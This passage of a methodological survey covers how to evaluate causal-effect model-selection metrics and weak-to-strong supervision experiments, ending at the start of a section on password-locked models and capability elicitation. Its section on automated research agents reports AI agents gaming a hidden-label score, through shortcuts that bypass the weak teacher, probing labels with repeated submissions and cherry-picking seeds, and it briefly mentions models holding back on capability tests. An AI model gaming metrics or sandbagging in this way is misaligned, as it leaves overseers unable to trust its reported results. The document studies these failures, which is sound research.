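The simplest metric measures how well an estimator predicts the outcomes that people actually had. It works only for estimators that calculate the effect from predicted outcomes. An *S-learner* predicts outcomes with one model that takes the treatment as an input, while a *T-learner* uses separate models for treated and untreated people. Both then subtract the predicted outcome without treatment from the predicted outcome with it. Many newer estimators output only the effect, so this metric can't score them.

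A *plug-in* metric compares the candidate with a second estimate of the effect, $\tilde\tau(x)$, which the evaluator fits on held-out data. It can score any candidate, but the evaluator must first choose a good estimator for $\tilde\tau$, which is the same problem the metric was meant to solve.

The third option is to construct a *pseudo-outcome* for each person, a number that may be far from that person's effect but equals $\tau(x)$ on average if its ingredients are right. In the *doubly robust* version, the ingredients are estimates $\tilde\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu_0$ of the average outcomes and $\tilde\pi$ of the chance of treatment. For a treated person with outcome $Y$, the pseudo-outcome is

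$$\tilde\mu_1(x) - \tilde\mu_0(x) + \frac{Y - \tilde\mu_1(x)}{\tilde\pi(x)},$$

and for an untreated person the last term becomes $-(Y - \tilde\mu_0(x))/(1 - \tilde\pi(x))$. Suppose a treated patient has an outcome of 12, the models predict 10 with treatment and 7 without, and such patients have a 25% chance of treatment. The pseudo-outcome is $3 + 2/0.25 = 11$. Single values like this are very noisy, but errors in the ingredients partly cancel in the average. If $\tilde\mu_1$ is too high by 2 and $\tilde\pi$ is 0.5 when the true chance is 0.45, the average is off by only $2 \times (1 - 0.45/0.5) = 0.2$.

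Two other metrics of this kind appear below. *Matching* fills in the missing outcome with the outcome of the most similar person in the other group. The *R score* subtracts the predictable part of the outcome and of the treatment, then measures how well the estimated effect predicts what remains of the outcome from what remains of the treatment.

### Accurate outcomes, wrong effects

Suppose a patient's average outcome would be 10 with treatment and 7 without it.

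| | With treatment | Without treatment | Effect | Average squared outcome error | Effect error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10 | 7 | 3 | | |
| Estimator P | 11 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Estimator Q | 11.5 | 8.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 0 |

P predicts both outcomes better, with errors of +1 and −1, but these errors add up in the subtraction. Q's errors of +1.5 and +1.5 cancel. In general, if the two outcome errors are $e_1$ and $e_0$, the squared effect error is

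$$(e_1 - e_0)^2 = e_1^2 + e_0^2 - 2e_1e_0.$$

A measure of outcome prediction captures the two squares and misses the product.

Good outcome prediction still limits the error in estimated effects. Since $(e_1 - e_0)^2$ is never more than $2e_1^2 + 2e_0^2$, the squared PEHE in a trial that treats a random half of the participants is at most four times the average squared error of the outcome model, not counting noise in the outcomes. P is exactly at this limit. An evaluator can rarely use the limit as a guarantee, because the amount of noise is unknown, but the limit shows that outcome prediction is most misleading when effects are small compared with the errors in predicted outcomes.

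Curth and van der Schaar checked whether this happens in practice. They used every metric to select from the same pool, which contained only estimators that predict outcomes. In some settings, pseudo-outcome metrics still selected estimators with better effect estimates and worse outcome predictions, even when treatment was random. Reweighting the outcome errors to correct for differences between treated and untreated people did not change this, so the likely cause is that outcome error doesn't measure how well an estimator predicts effects.

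### Bias towards similar estimators

Plug-in metrics measure the right thing, but with an error of their own. Write $e$ for the candidate's error, $\hat\tau - \tau$, and $b$ for the error of the second estimate, $\tilde\tau - \tau$. The metric computes

$$(\hat\tau - \tilde\tau)^2 = (e - b)^2 = e^2 - 2eb + b^2.$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The middle term lowers the score of any candidate whose errors resemble the metric's. If the true effect is 3 and the second estimate is 4, a candidate that also predicts 4 gets a perfect score of 0, while a more accurate candidate that predicts 2.5 gets 2.25.

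Curth and van der Schaar call this *congeniality bias*, and they designed an experiment to look for it. They took features from the ACIC 2016 competition data sets and simulated their own treatments and outcomes. They made ten candidates by combining each of five strategies (including S- and T-learners) with both linear regression and boosted decision trees. Each time a metric failed to select the best candidate, they recorded what kind it selected instead.

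Plug-in metrics based on an S-learner chose S-learners disproportionately often, and those based on several other strategies had a similar bias. Metrics built with trees tended to choose trees, and those built with linear regression tended to choose linear candidates, except for pseudo-outcome metrics, which chose trees more often. Pseudo-outcome metrics were less biased towards their own strategy and performed best overall. Leaving out the cases where the metric was right doesn't fully separate bias from merit, though, because the second-best candidate may also be of the favoured kind.

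Guo and colleagues' work helps explain the advantage of pseudo-outcomes. They study the *relative error*, the difference between two candidates' squared errors:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\tau_1^2 - \hat\tau_2^2 - 2(\hat\tau_1 - \hat\tau_2)\,\tau\big].$$

In the relative error, the unknown effect appears only once and isn't squared. Estimating the relative error reliably requires only that the product of the outcome models' errors and the treatment model's error shrink fast enough as the data grow, whereas estimating a single candidate's error requires each of those errors to shrink fast enough.

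Substituting the doubly robust pseudo-outcome for $\tau$ in this formula gives exactly the difference between two candidates' doubly robust scores. An evaluator can therefore have more confidence in the ranking than in the scores. For the patient whose pseudo-outcome was 11, a candidate that predicted the true effect of 3 would have a squared error of 64, but most of that noise cancels when comparing two candidates.

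### How much performance the metrics lose

*Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation* (Mahajan, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison of such metrics with the oracle. The study trained 415 estimators on each of 78 data sets and used 34 metrics to choose among them. Of the data sets, 75 came from ACIC 2016 and three from RealCause (Twins and two versions of LaLonde's job training data). The table gives the chosen estimator's extra squared error as a percentage of the error of the best estimator in the pool.

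| Metric | Kind | ACIC 2016 | LaLonde CPS | LaLonde PSID | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner | Plug-in | 56% | 16% | 42% | 31% |
| S-learner | Plug-in | 95% | 90% | 74% | 29% |
| Doubly robust | Pseudo-outcome | 56% | 16% | 41% | 32% |
| Matching | Pseudo-outcome | 360% | 23% | 50% | 38% |
| R score | Pseudo-outcome | 400% | 83% | 67% | 60% |

A squared error that is 56% higher corresponds to a PEHE about 25% higher when PEHE is defined with the square root. The measure compares these choices only with the oracle, so it doesn't measure how much better they are than always using one good estimator.

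The T-learner plug-in did as well as the doubly robust metric here, but plug-ins of this kind were among the worst metrics in Curth and van der Schaar's experiment. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning, since they used automated searches to choose the models inside each metric. This is consistent with the algebra, because better models make $b$ smaller, which limits the possible bias.

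A few very bad choices can also dominate an average. One metric, based on the gain from treating the people with the largest estimated effects first, chose estimators on the Twins data set whose average squared error was 20 million times the best one's. The standard error was almost as large as the average, so a few very bad choices must account for most of it. The excess fell to 24% when the evaluator first picked the best estimator of each type with a metric suited to that type, then used the main metric only to compare the winners. Across all metrics and data sets, this two-stage method did better in about 29% of cases and was never significantly worse.

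Machlanski and colleagues report PEHE itself, averaged over ten versions of each data set. In the News data, the treatment is reading an article on a phone instead of a desktop computer, and the outcome is a simulated rating of the experience.

| How the estimator was chosen | IHDP | News | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.585 | 1.540 | 0.317 |
| Matching, one neighbour | 0.718 | 1.738 | 0.326 |
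| Outcome prediction | 0.786 | 1.708 | 0.319 |
| R score, kernel regression | 1.495 | 1.604 | 0.322 |
| Plug-in, T-learner with kernel regression | 1.341 | 2.918 | 0.320 |
| Plug-in, S-learner with boosted trees | 6.998 | 2.701 | 0.317 |

The R score does badly on IHDP but is the best of the metrics shown on News. The last plug-in has twelve times the oracle's error on IHDP but matches the oracle on Twins, where the choice makes little difference. Outcome prediction does fairly well throughout, although it could score only three of the estimator types. The standard errors on IHDP are about 0.2 for the first three rows, so matching's small lead over outcome prediction may be due to chance.

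When the oracle chose the settings, nearly every type of estimator was competitive with the best published results. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric matters more than the choice of estimator.

They also used a data set called Jobs, in which nobody knows the individual effects. They estimated the unemployment that would result from giving job training to everyone with a positive estimated effect. The oracle's choice scored 0.121, and the best metric's choice scored 0.220. Some of that gap is probably due to the winner's curse, because this oracle's choice is made and scored on the same noisy test sample.

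### From simulated to real data

*Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, May 2026) tests whether results from such data carry over to practice. It covers 112 semi-simulated and five real benchmark instances, and its main comparison has 19 estimators. PEHE can't be computed on real data, so the study uses three observable metrics that score an estimator on how well it ranks the people with the largest treatment effects first. *Uplift@20* is the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people among the 20% with the largest estimated effects. *Qini* and *RATE* summarise such differences over all possible cut-offs, and RATE gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

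DragonNet, a neural network designed to estimate treatment effects, had the best average PEHE on the semi-simulated data. Its average ranks under the three observable metrics were 13, 12.3 and 10.3 out of 19. Someone who chose by PEHE would apparently have picked a below-average estimator for deciding whom to treat.

These ranks are weaker evidence than the 117 instances suggest, because they describe one estimator and appear to average over only three families of data (IHDP, ACIC 2016 and Twins). DragonNet ranked sixth on ACIC 2016 and 18th on IHDP by Uplift@20.

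The IHDP result is also doubtful, because the published PEHE and policy values are incompatible. Policy value is the average outcome if everyone with a positive estimated effect gets the treatment. A wrong decision about a person lowers that person's outcome by no more than the error in their estimated effect. DragonNet's PEHE on IHDP is 0.65, so its policy value can't be more than 0.65 below that of the best possible policy. Yet its published policy value is 10.37, while another estimator's is 17.14. These figures can't all describe the same data on the same scale. One possible explanation is that DragonNet's averages leave out some versions of IHDP.

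The metrics disagree much less on ACIC 2016. The best model by PEHE is an *X-learner* (a refinement of the T-learner) built with boosted trees. This model ranks second by Uplift@20 and fifth by RATE.

Panagopoulos also compared complete rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The observable ranking metrics had an average correlation of 0.355 with each other and 0.256 with the metrics based on the truth. The difference is statistically significant, but 100 of the 111 instances in this test are versions of IHDP. A correlation of 0.355 is also low for metrics that are supposed to measure similar things. A test set is commonly a tenth of the data, which for IHDP is 75 infants. The top 20% is then 15 infants, so Uplift@20 would depend on the test scores of about three treated infants.

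The observable metrics can also be wrong, because they use the raw difference between treated and untreated people without adjusting for who gets treated. Suppose a drug raises everyone's outcome by 2. Doctors give it mainly to sicker patients, so the treated group would have averaged 5 without it, while the untreated group averages 9. The raw difference is $(5 + 2) - 9 = -2$, so a helpful drug appears harmful. When treatment isn't random, a disagreement with PEHE may come from bias in the observable metric.

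The two kinds of metric also measure different things. An estimator that adds 5 to every true effect has a poor PEHE but ranks people perfectly. With semi-simulated data, an evaluator could separate these explanations by computing the *true* average effect among the top 20%. If DragonNet did well on that measure and badly on Uplift@20, the raw differences would explain its bad Uplift@20 score.

Panagopoulos's second comparison avoids part of this problem by using the same observable metrics on both kinds of data. X-learners and DragonNet had the best average ranks on semi-simulated data, whereas doubly robust and R-learners, which are built on the same ideas as the corresponding metrics, had the best on real data. But by Uplift@20, a different method did best on each of the four real data sets in the main comparison. A fair test would also measure how well rankings carry over from one real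 data set to another, since rankings from a simulation may not carry over any better than that.

The cleanest evidence comes from a pair of data sets with almost 14 million records from Criteo, an advertising company. They share the same features and treatments, but one has real purchases as outcomes and the other has simulated outcomes. Panagopoulos ran six estimators once on each data set. A T-learner with trees came first on the simulated version by the metrics based on the truth. An X-learner with trees came first on the real version by the observable metrics, with the T-learner tied for second. Panagopoulos describes this as partial transfer.

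The detailed results report Uplift@20 for both versions, which allows a stricter comparison. An S-learner with a linear model came last on the simulated outcomes, with 26% of the winner's score, but second on the real outcomes, with 99%. The type of outcome alone plausibly explains this change. Real purchases are yes-or-no events, for which the study uses logistic regression, and an S-learner built this way estimates larger effects for people who are more likely to buy. With ordinary linear regression, it estimates the same effect for everyone, so it can't rank people.

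### What a test bed has to vary

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) defend simulation in *Position*, a paper on causal machine learning. They argue that only fully synthetic data let a researcher change one property at a time, such as the amount of noise or the strength of confounding, and see how the change affects a method. In real data, these properties are already set and can't be varied separately. They recommend starting with a simple case and adding complications one at a time.

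Poinsot and colleagues are more critical of semi-simulated data, which look realistic but contain choices that few readers notice. They describe an earlier experiment in which researchers kept IHDP's infants and changed only the outcome formulas, and the ranking of estimators changed considerably. They also tested RealCause on IHDP. For the version of IHDP used in the original RealCause paper, they reproduced that paper's error of 0.17 in the average effect, whose true value was 4.02. With 20 other random seeds, the error averaged 0.38 and reached 1.77. Over 100 versions of IHDP with one seed, it averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45. The evaluator still knows the truth in the generated data, since the model defines it, but these errors weaken the claim that the data resemble their source.

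Together, these studies suggest what a test bed for metrics should vary.

| Property | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Complexity of the effect | In Curth and van der Schaar's data, S-learners did relatively well when the effect was the same for everyone, and T-learners when it varied in complex ways |
| How people come to be treated | Confounding changes which metrics improve on outcome prediction, and it biases raw differences |
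| Form of the outcomes | New formulas changed the rankings on IHDP, and simulated outcomes changed them on Criteo |
| Fit between the data and the models | Features that act through thresholds favour trees, both as candidates and inside metrics |
| Candidate pool | A metric can look good because the best candidates happen to share its errors |

Changing one property at a time identifies causes but can miss interactions between properties. Curth and van der Schaar found that the metrics that target effects had the largest advantage over outcome prediction when treatment was random and the effect complex, or when treatment was confounded and the effect simple. An evaluator who varied complexity only under random treatment would have drawn the wrong conclusion about confounded data. At least confounding and effect complexity should vary together.

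Reports should give results for each setting separately, because an overall average depends on how many data sets the test bed contains from each. Poinsot and colleagues ask researchers to state the causal models, the questions asked of them, the training data, the procedure that generates all three, and the resulting mix of cases. In Mahajan and colleagues' study, 75 of the 78 data sets come from one competition, so an average over all of them would barely reflect results on the other three.

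Evaluators should also hold back some generated data for a final test. Machlanski and colleagues warn that developers who keep checking PEHE on a benchmark can otherwise leak the truth into an estimator's design. Holding back data is easy with a simulator, because the evaluator can change the formulas and generate new data.

A test bed should also include cases that break the assumptions. Poinsot and colleagues did this with a method for predicting what would have happened to an individual under a different treatment. Changing the shape of the noise, which violated one of the method's assumptions, did no significant harm. They then trained the method on data from two causal models that produce identical observable data but give different answers about what would have happened. It always learned the same model, so it made large errors whenever the other was true.

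Unrecorded differences between patients can mislead a metric. Suppose treated patients have an average outcome of 7 and untreated patients 5. In one case, doctors assigned the treatment at random and its effect is 2. In another, the treated patients were healthier in some unrecorded way and would have averaged 7 without treatment, so the effect is 0. Any metric computed from the recorded data gives the same scores in both cases and selects the same estimator. With simulated data, the evaluator can gradually increase the hidden difference and report how large it must be before the selected estimator is no longer the best.

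## Using a model trained on the truth as a ceiling

An evaluator can simulate a drug's effect with formulas, but nobody can write one for whether a long technical argument is sound. To study supervision on tasks that people can't judge, researchers take tasks with known answers, hide the answers, and use a weak model in place of the human judge.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out the standard design:

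1. Train a small model on true labels from half of the data. This model is the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher label the other half, and train a strong model on those labels, mistakes included. This model is the student.
3. Train the same strong model on true labels. This is the ceiling model.

All three then answer test questions whose true answers the evaluator knows. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

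$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

This is the fraction of the gap recovered, with the teacher as comparator and the ceiling model in place of an oracle selector.

A student that copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0. The hope is that the strong model can already do the task, and that the teacher's labels only have to indicate which task that is.

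Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested this with models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR ranged from near zero with the smallest teachers to over 40% when teacher and student were close in size. PGR was about 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The researchers also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where the teacher disagreed. On the language tasks, this raised the median PGR for the smallest teacher and largest student from about 25% to nearly 80%.

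PGR does not compare the student with the strong model before fine-tuning, though that comparison would be useful. In the chess experiments, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. A student can therefore have a positive PGR even though fine-tuning made it worse.

### When the gap is one question wide

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) used the design to train reward models that choose between two replies. The test set in one of its experiments had 1,222 pairs. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracies, which are averages over three runs.

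| Model | Accuracy | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 87.97% | 1,075 |
| Ceiling | 88.05% | 1,076 |
| Student, trained with the confidence reward | 89.20% | 1,090 |

PGR is 1.23/0.08, or 1,537.5%, because the student beat the teacher by 15 pairs while the ceiling model beat the teacher by only one. If the ceiling model had judged two more pairs correctly, PGR would have been about 500%, and with two fewer it would have been about −1,500%. The teacher's and ceiling model's accuracies each varied between runs with a standard deviation of more than 0.4 points, at least five times the 0.08-point gap between them.

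In another experiment, where the gap was 5.31 points, a student had a PGR of 32.2%. If the ceiling model had answered one more question correctly, the student's PGR would have been 31.6%.

An evaluator can estimate this instability in advance. Let $P$ be the PGR, $g$ the gap between ceiling and teacher, and $\sigma_s$, $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ the standard errors of the student's, ceiling's and teacher's scores. If the errors are independent and small compared with $g$, the standard error of PGR is about

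$$\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + P^2\sigma_c^2 + (1-P)^2\sigma_w^2}}{g}.$$

When each score has a standard error of one point and $P$ is 0.5, this gives 0.06 for a gap of 20 points and 0.24 for a gap of 5.

The ceiling can even fall below the teacher. Le and colleagues trained models on one preference data set and tested them on another. In one test the teacher scored 59.43%, the ceiling 58.40% and a student 56.82%. The student did worst, yet its PGR was 253%, because the formula's numerator and denominator were both negative. For such tests they sensibly reported the difference in accuracy between student and teacher instead.

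### What moves the ceiling

Some students beat their ceilings by more than one or two pairs. Le and colleagues developed a training method that keeps the student's internal representations close to those of the original model. Across 12 combinations of data set and model family, students trained this way scored 0.11 points above the ceiling on average and beat it in at least seven of them.

These students had worse labels than the ceiling models but a better training method. To separate the two effects, an evaluator can train the strong model four times, once for each combination of label type and training method. Burns and colleagues made the important part of this comparison. Training on the text of the preference data, without the labels, improved their students, but it also improved models trained on true labels, so they gave the ceiling the same extra step. PGR still rose by 10 to 20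 percentage points.

How the ceiling model learns from the true labels can matter as much as having them. On some of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues got an average accuracy of 82% by fine-tuning the whole strong model on true labels, but 72% by using those labels to train only a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. If a teacher scores 60% and its student 70%, the student's PGR is 45% against the first ceiling and 83% against the second.

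The source of the true labels also matters. In the transfer tests by Le and colleagues, models trained on true labels from a different data set scored on average 5.22 points below models trained on true labels from the data set used for testing. Replacing the other data set's true labels with labels from a weak teacher lowered scores by only another 0.23 to 2.83 points, depending on the method.

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) exceeded the ceiling on mathematics problems. They trained a student on only the teacher's most consistent answers, then used it to answer the questions they had discarded. A final student trained on both sets reached 81.5% on GSM8K, a PGR of 120.5%, where their figures imply a ceiling of about 80.4%. This was the best result across several filtering thresholds, so part of the excess may be luck.

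True labels can leak into the student's score as well. A student often improves at first and then starts to copy its teacher's errors. On the language tasks, using the true labels to choose when to stop training raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Burns and colleagues say this isn't a valid method. They also scored their methods against the truth many times during development, but held out the full GPT-4 model and about half of the language tasks.

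### A theoretical oracle

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, study a different reference point, an ideal method that may be impossible to carry out in practice. They call it an oracle procedure, although it never sees a true label for the task.

They assume that a strong model's answers are a mixture of hidden concepts, such as personas, and that adapting the model to a task should change only how often each concept appears. If $p(y \mid x, k)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ under concept $k$, and $q(k \mid x)$ is the weight that the task requires, the target is

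$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_k q(k \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, k).$$

Suppose the strong model's answers are accurate, but 80% are formal and 20% are friendly, and users want friendly answers. The weak teacher is always friendly and often wrong. A student trained on the teacher's answers becomes friendlier and less accurate. Another approach, *label refinement*, gives the strong model the teacher's answers as examples and has it write new ones. These stay accurate, but some are still formal. The oracle procedure sorts the strong model's answers by concept and finds the concept closest to the teacher's. It uses the teacher to weight the concepts and takes the answers from the strong model, so the result is friendly and accurate.

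Somerstep and colleagues prove that the oracle procedure's error shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows, while the other two methods always keep some error. The proof assumes that the concepts are different enough to tell apart and that the answers follow a known mathematical form. They doubt that the procedure is practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, though a simplified version worked in a small experiment on teaching GPT-4o mini a persona.

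In this theory the target $q(y \mid x)$ is fixed, and the best possible result is to match it with zero error. A ceiling model may fall short of such a target, so a student with a PGR of 1 may still be well below what the strong model could do.

### Nine agents and a hidden answer key

PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate, so AI agents can try to raise it without human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this job to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The experiment used three tasks, each with a second test set that differed from the training data.

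| Task | Training data and first test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two chat replies | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Judge whether a maths answer is right | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition problems, 2024 and 2025 |
| Judge whether a program is right | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

The agents worked on the chat task. Each had its own computing environment and a different, deliberately vague research direction, and they shared findings on a forum. The researchers removed the true labels from these environments, so to test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked.

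Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. One of their better methods looked for a direction in the student's activations that separates true from false statements, and gave more weight to training examples where this direction agreed with the teacher. It then adjusted the student so that its preference between two replies didn't depend on their order. This method scored 0.93.

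The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to the other two tasks, changing only their settings. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the coding score of the best human-tuned method. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on coding. It relied on the student's own untrained predictions, which were much weaker on coding.

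In a test with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system, one of the agents' methods improved results by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical account it scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the result doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect that they used too simple a way of reading the large model's preferences. Because they tried only one idea, the test is too little evidence to conclude that such methods fail at scale.

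The agents also found ways to raise PGR without learning from a weak teacher. On the maths task, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so one agent ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On the coding task, agents wrote tests and ran the programs against them. They also worked out which programs came from the same language model and which of these groups contained more correct programs. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others.

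The second test sets didn't expose the maths and coding shortcuts, because the same shortcuts worked there. Running a program is a good way to find out whether it works, but doing so requires neither the teacher nor any hidden ability in the student, and it wouldn't help with a task whose answers nobody can check. PGR is itself a metric, and its target is how well a training method would work without an answer key. An agent can raise PGR without making the method any better at working without one.

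**Repeated scoring.** Each time an agent sees a score computed from hidden labels, it can learn something about those labels. Suppose the test set has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, and the ceiling model's accuracy is 20 points higher than the teacher's. Changing one prediction moves accuracy by 0.1 points and PGR by 0.005, and the direction of the change reveals the true label. The agents did this for the five predictions they were least sure of. If half of those were already right, correcting the rest would add only about 0.0125 to PGR in this example.

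Choosing among random seeds can add more to PGR. If 100 equally good students differ in measured accuracy only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best measured score will on average be 2.5 points too high, which adds 0.125 to PGR. Some agents tried many seeds, kept the best-scoring model, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully but used the same tricks. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set. The 0.97 therefore measures how well the agents did on a score they could check as often as they liked. The maths and coding results are better evidence about the methods because the agents developed them on another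 task, although retuning the settings may have introduced some of the same luck.

### Labels without a teacher

A strong model may be able to label its own training data. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method for this called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model. For labels $y_i$ on examples $x_i$, the score is

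$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - (\text{number of contradictions}).$$

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others. The second penalises contradictions, for example labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck.

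The researchers used the resulting labels to train models from the Llama 3 family and compared the results with training on reference labels.

| Task | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on reference labels | Source of the reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, judging solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | True labels |
| TruthfulQA, spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | True labels |
| Predicting a blog author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | True labels |
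| Alpaca, choosing the better reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | One human annotator per example |

On the first three tasks, ICM came within about a point of the ceiling. The Alpaca reference isn't a ceiling, because the test labels came from a majority vote of four people while the training labels came from one person. The Alpaca result still shows that a model can do better with its own labels than with one annotator's.

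Randomly changing true labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's gave substantially worse results than using ICM's labels, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why ICM's labels worked. An evaluator who knew only the accuracy of each set of labels would have missed this difference.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM had to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without giving the model this definition. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had no basis for connecting the sun with quality. The method can find only concepts that are already salient in the model.

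They also trained a reward model with ICM and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Those scores came from another reward model, so this comparison had no ceiling based on the truth.

### Three stress tests

Standard benchmarks may make such methods look better than they are. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built data sets with three difficulties they expect in real use. They tested several methods that use no labels, including a form of repeated prompting that earlier work had found to be about as accurate as ICM while using much less compute. They also tested *easy-to-hard* training, in which a classifier learns from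 true labels on an easy task, here comparing the sizes of two numbers. As ceilings, they used prompts containing true labels and classifiers trained on true labels.

The models had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a GSM8K problem. In one version, the prompt added that a professor favoured one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points compared with the unmodified problems. Extra punctuation, a less noticeable cue, usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

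A similar problem appeared with political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's predictions matched the statement's political leaning more closely than its correctness. An evaluator without the factual labels could easily have mistaken a detector of political leaning for a detector of truth.

**Unbalanced data.** Someone who wants to detect malicious commands will have mostly harmless examples to learn from. Canavan and colleagues measured the chance that a method ranks a malicious sequence of computer commands as more suspicious than a harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were harmless, no method exceeded 0.75 except easy-to-hard training, which doesn't use those examples and scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model. It scored only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model, although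 at least one label-free method reached 0.75 with that model when the data were balanced.

Imbalance didn't always hurt performance. On GSM8K, two of the label-free methods did as well or better when every training example was wrong, but clearly worse when every example was right. The researchers had expected both kinds of imbalance to hurt.

**Questions without an answer.** The third data set mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good method should give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

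$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(\text{scores on maths})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{scores on an equal mix of both})}.$$

The value is 50% when both kinds of statement get the same spread of scores, and it approaches 100% when the opinions all get scores near the middle. Every label-free method and every easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that ranked correct solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time. The classifier used as a ceiling behaved as it should, but its training used a target of 0.5 for every opinion, which requires knowing which questions have no answer.

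These tests have limits. A mixture of arithmetic and politics is unrealistic, and some methods just learned to tell the two sources apart. The study didn't cover ICM or any method that trains a student on a weak model's labels. In other ways, the setup favored the methods tested. The label-free classifiers can find a direction that separates two groups of statements without indicating which group is true, and the researchers used the true labels to decide which group to count as true. They also chose which layer of the model to examine by its performance on the unmodified problems.

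Combining several classifiers, or mixing label-free and easy-to-hard training, helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use such failures could go unnoticed, because nobody would have the labels needed to detect them.

### Known answers in place of unknown ones

Every PGR in these experiments comes from a task with an answer key. On a task beyond human judgement, nobody could train the ceiling model or score the student, so any conclusion about such a task assumes that the experimental results carry over to it. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why those results may be too optimistic.

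The first concerns imitation. Larger students copied fewer of their weak teachers' mistakes, which raised PGR. But future models will have learned from vast amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person would say, so they may copy their human supervisors' mistakes more easily than the students copied a small model's.

The second is that the strong model's training text probably included people answering similar questions correctly, so the right behaviour may have been easy to bring out. Knowledge beyond the human level wouldn't appear in that text. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier to teach models that had learned from images without labels. These models still did much better than the classifier.

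Gender prediction comes closer to the real problem, because people are bad at it. Wen and colleagues' five annotators were right 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model. The evaluator could still score the model because the bloggers had stated their gender. There are other tasks that people judge poorly but for which somebody recorded the answer, but no such record exists for whether a new research plan is sound.

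A method's PGR can vary widely between tasks. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97 on the task where they developed it, 0.94 on a second and 0.47 on a third. Someone planning to use it on a fourth task without an answer key has no good reason to expect 0.97 rather than 0.47.

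## Testing capability and safety metrics on models with planted properties

A capability test can set only a lower limit on what a model can do. A model that repairs a software fault during a test can repair at least that fault, but one that fails doesn't necessarily lack the ability. It may have needed a clearer prompt, a tool or another attempt, or it may have held back.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as *exhibiting* a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions, and as *possessing* the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. The prompt can't supply the ability itself, so someone testing translation may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a dictionary. One successful prompt is enough to show that a model possesses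 a capability, but showing that it doesn't would mean ruling out every reasonable prompt.

### Higher estimates, but no oracle

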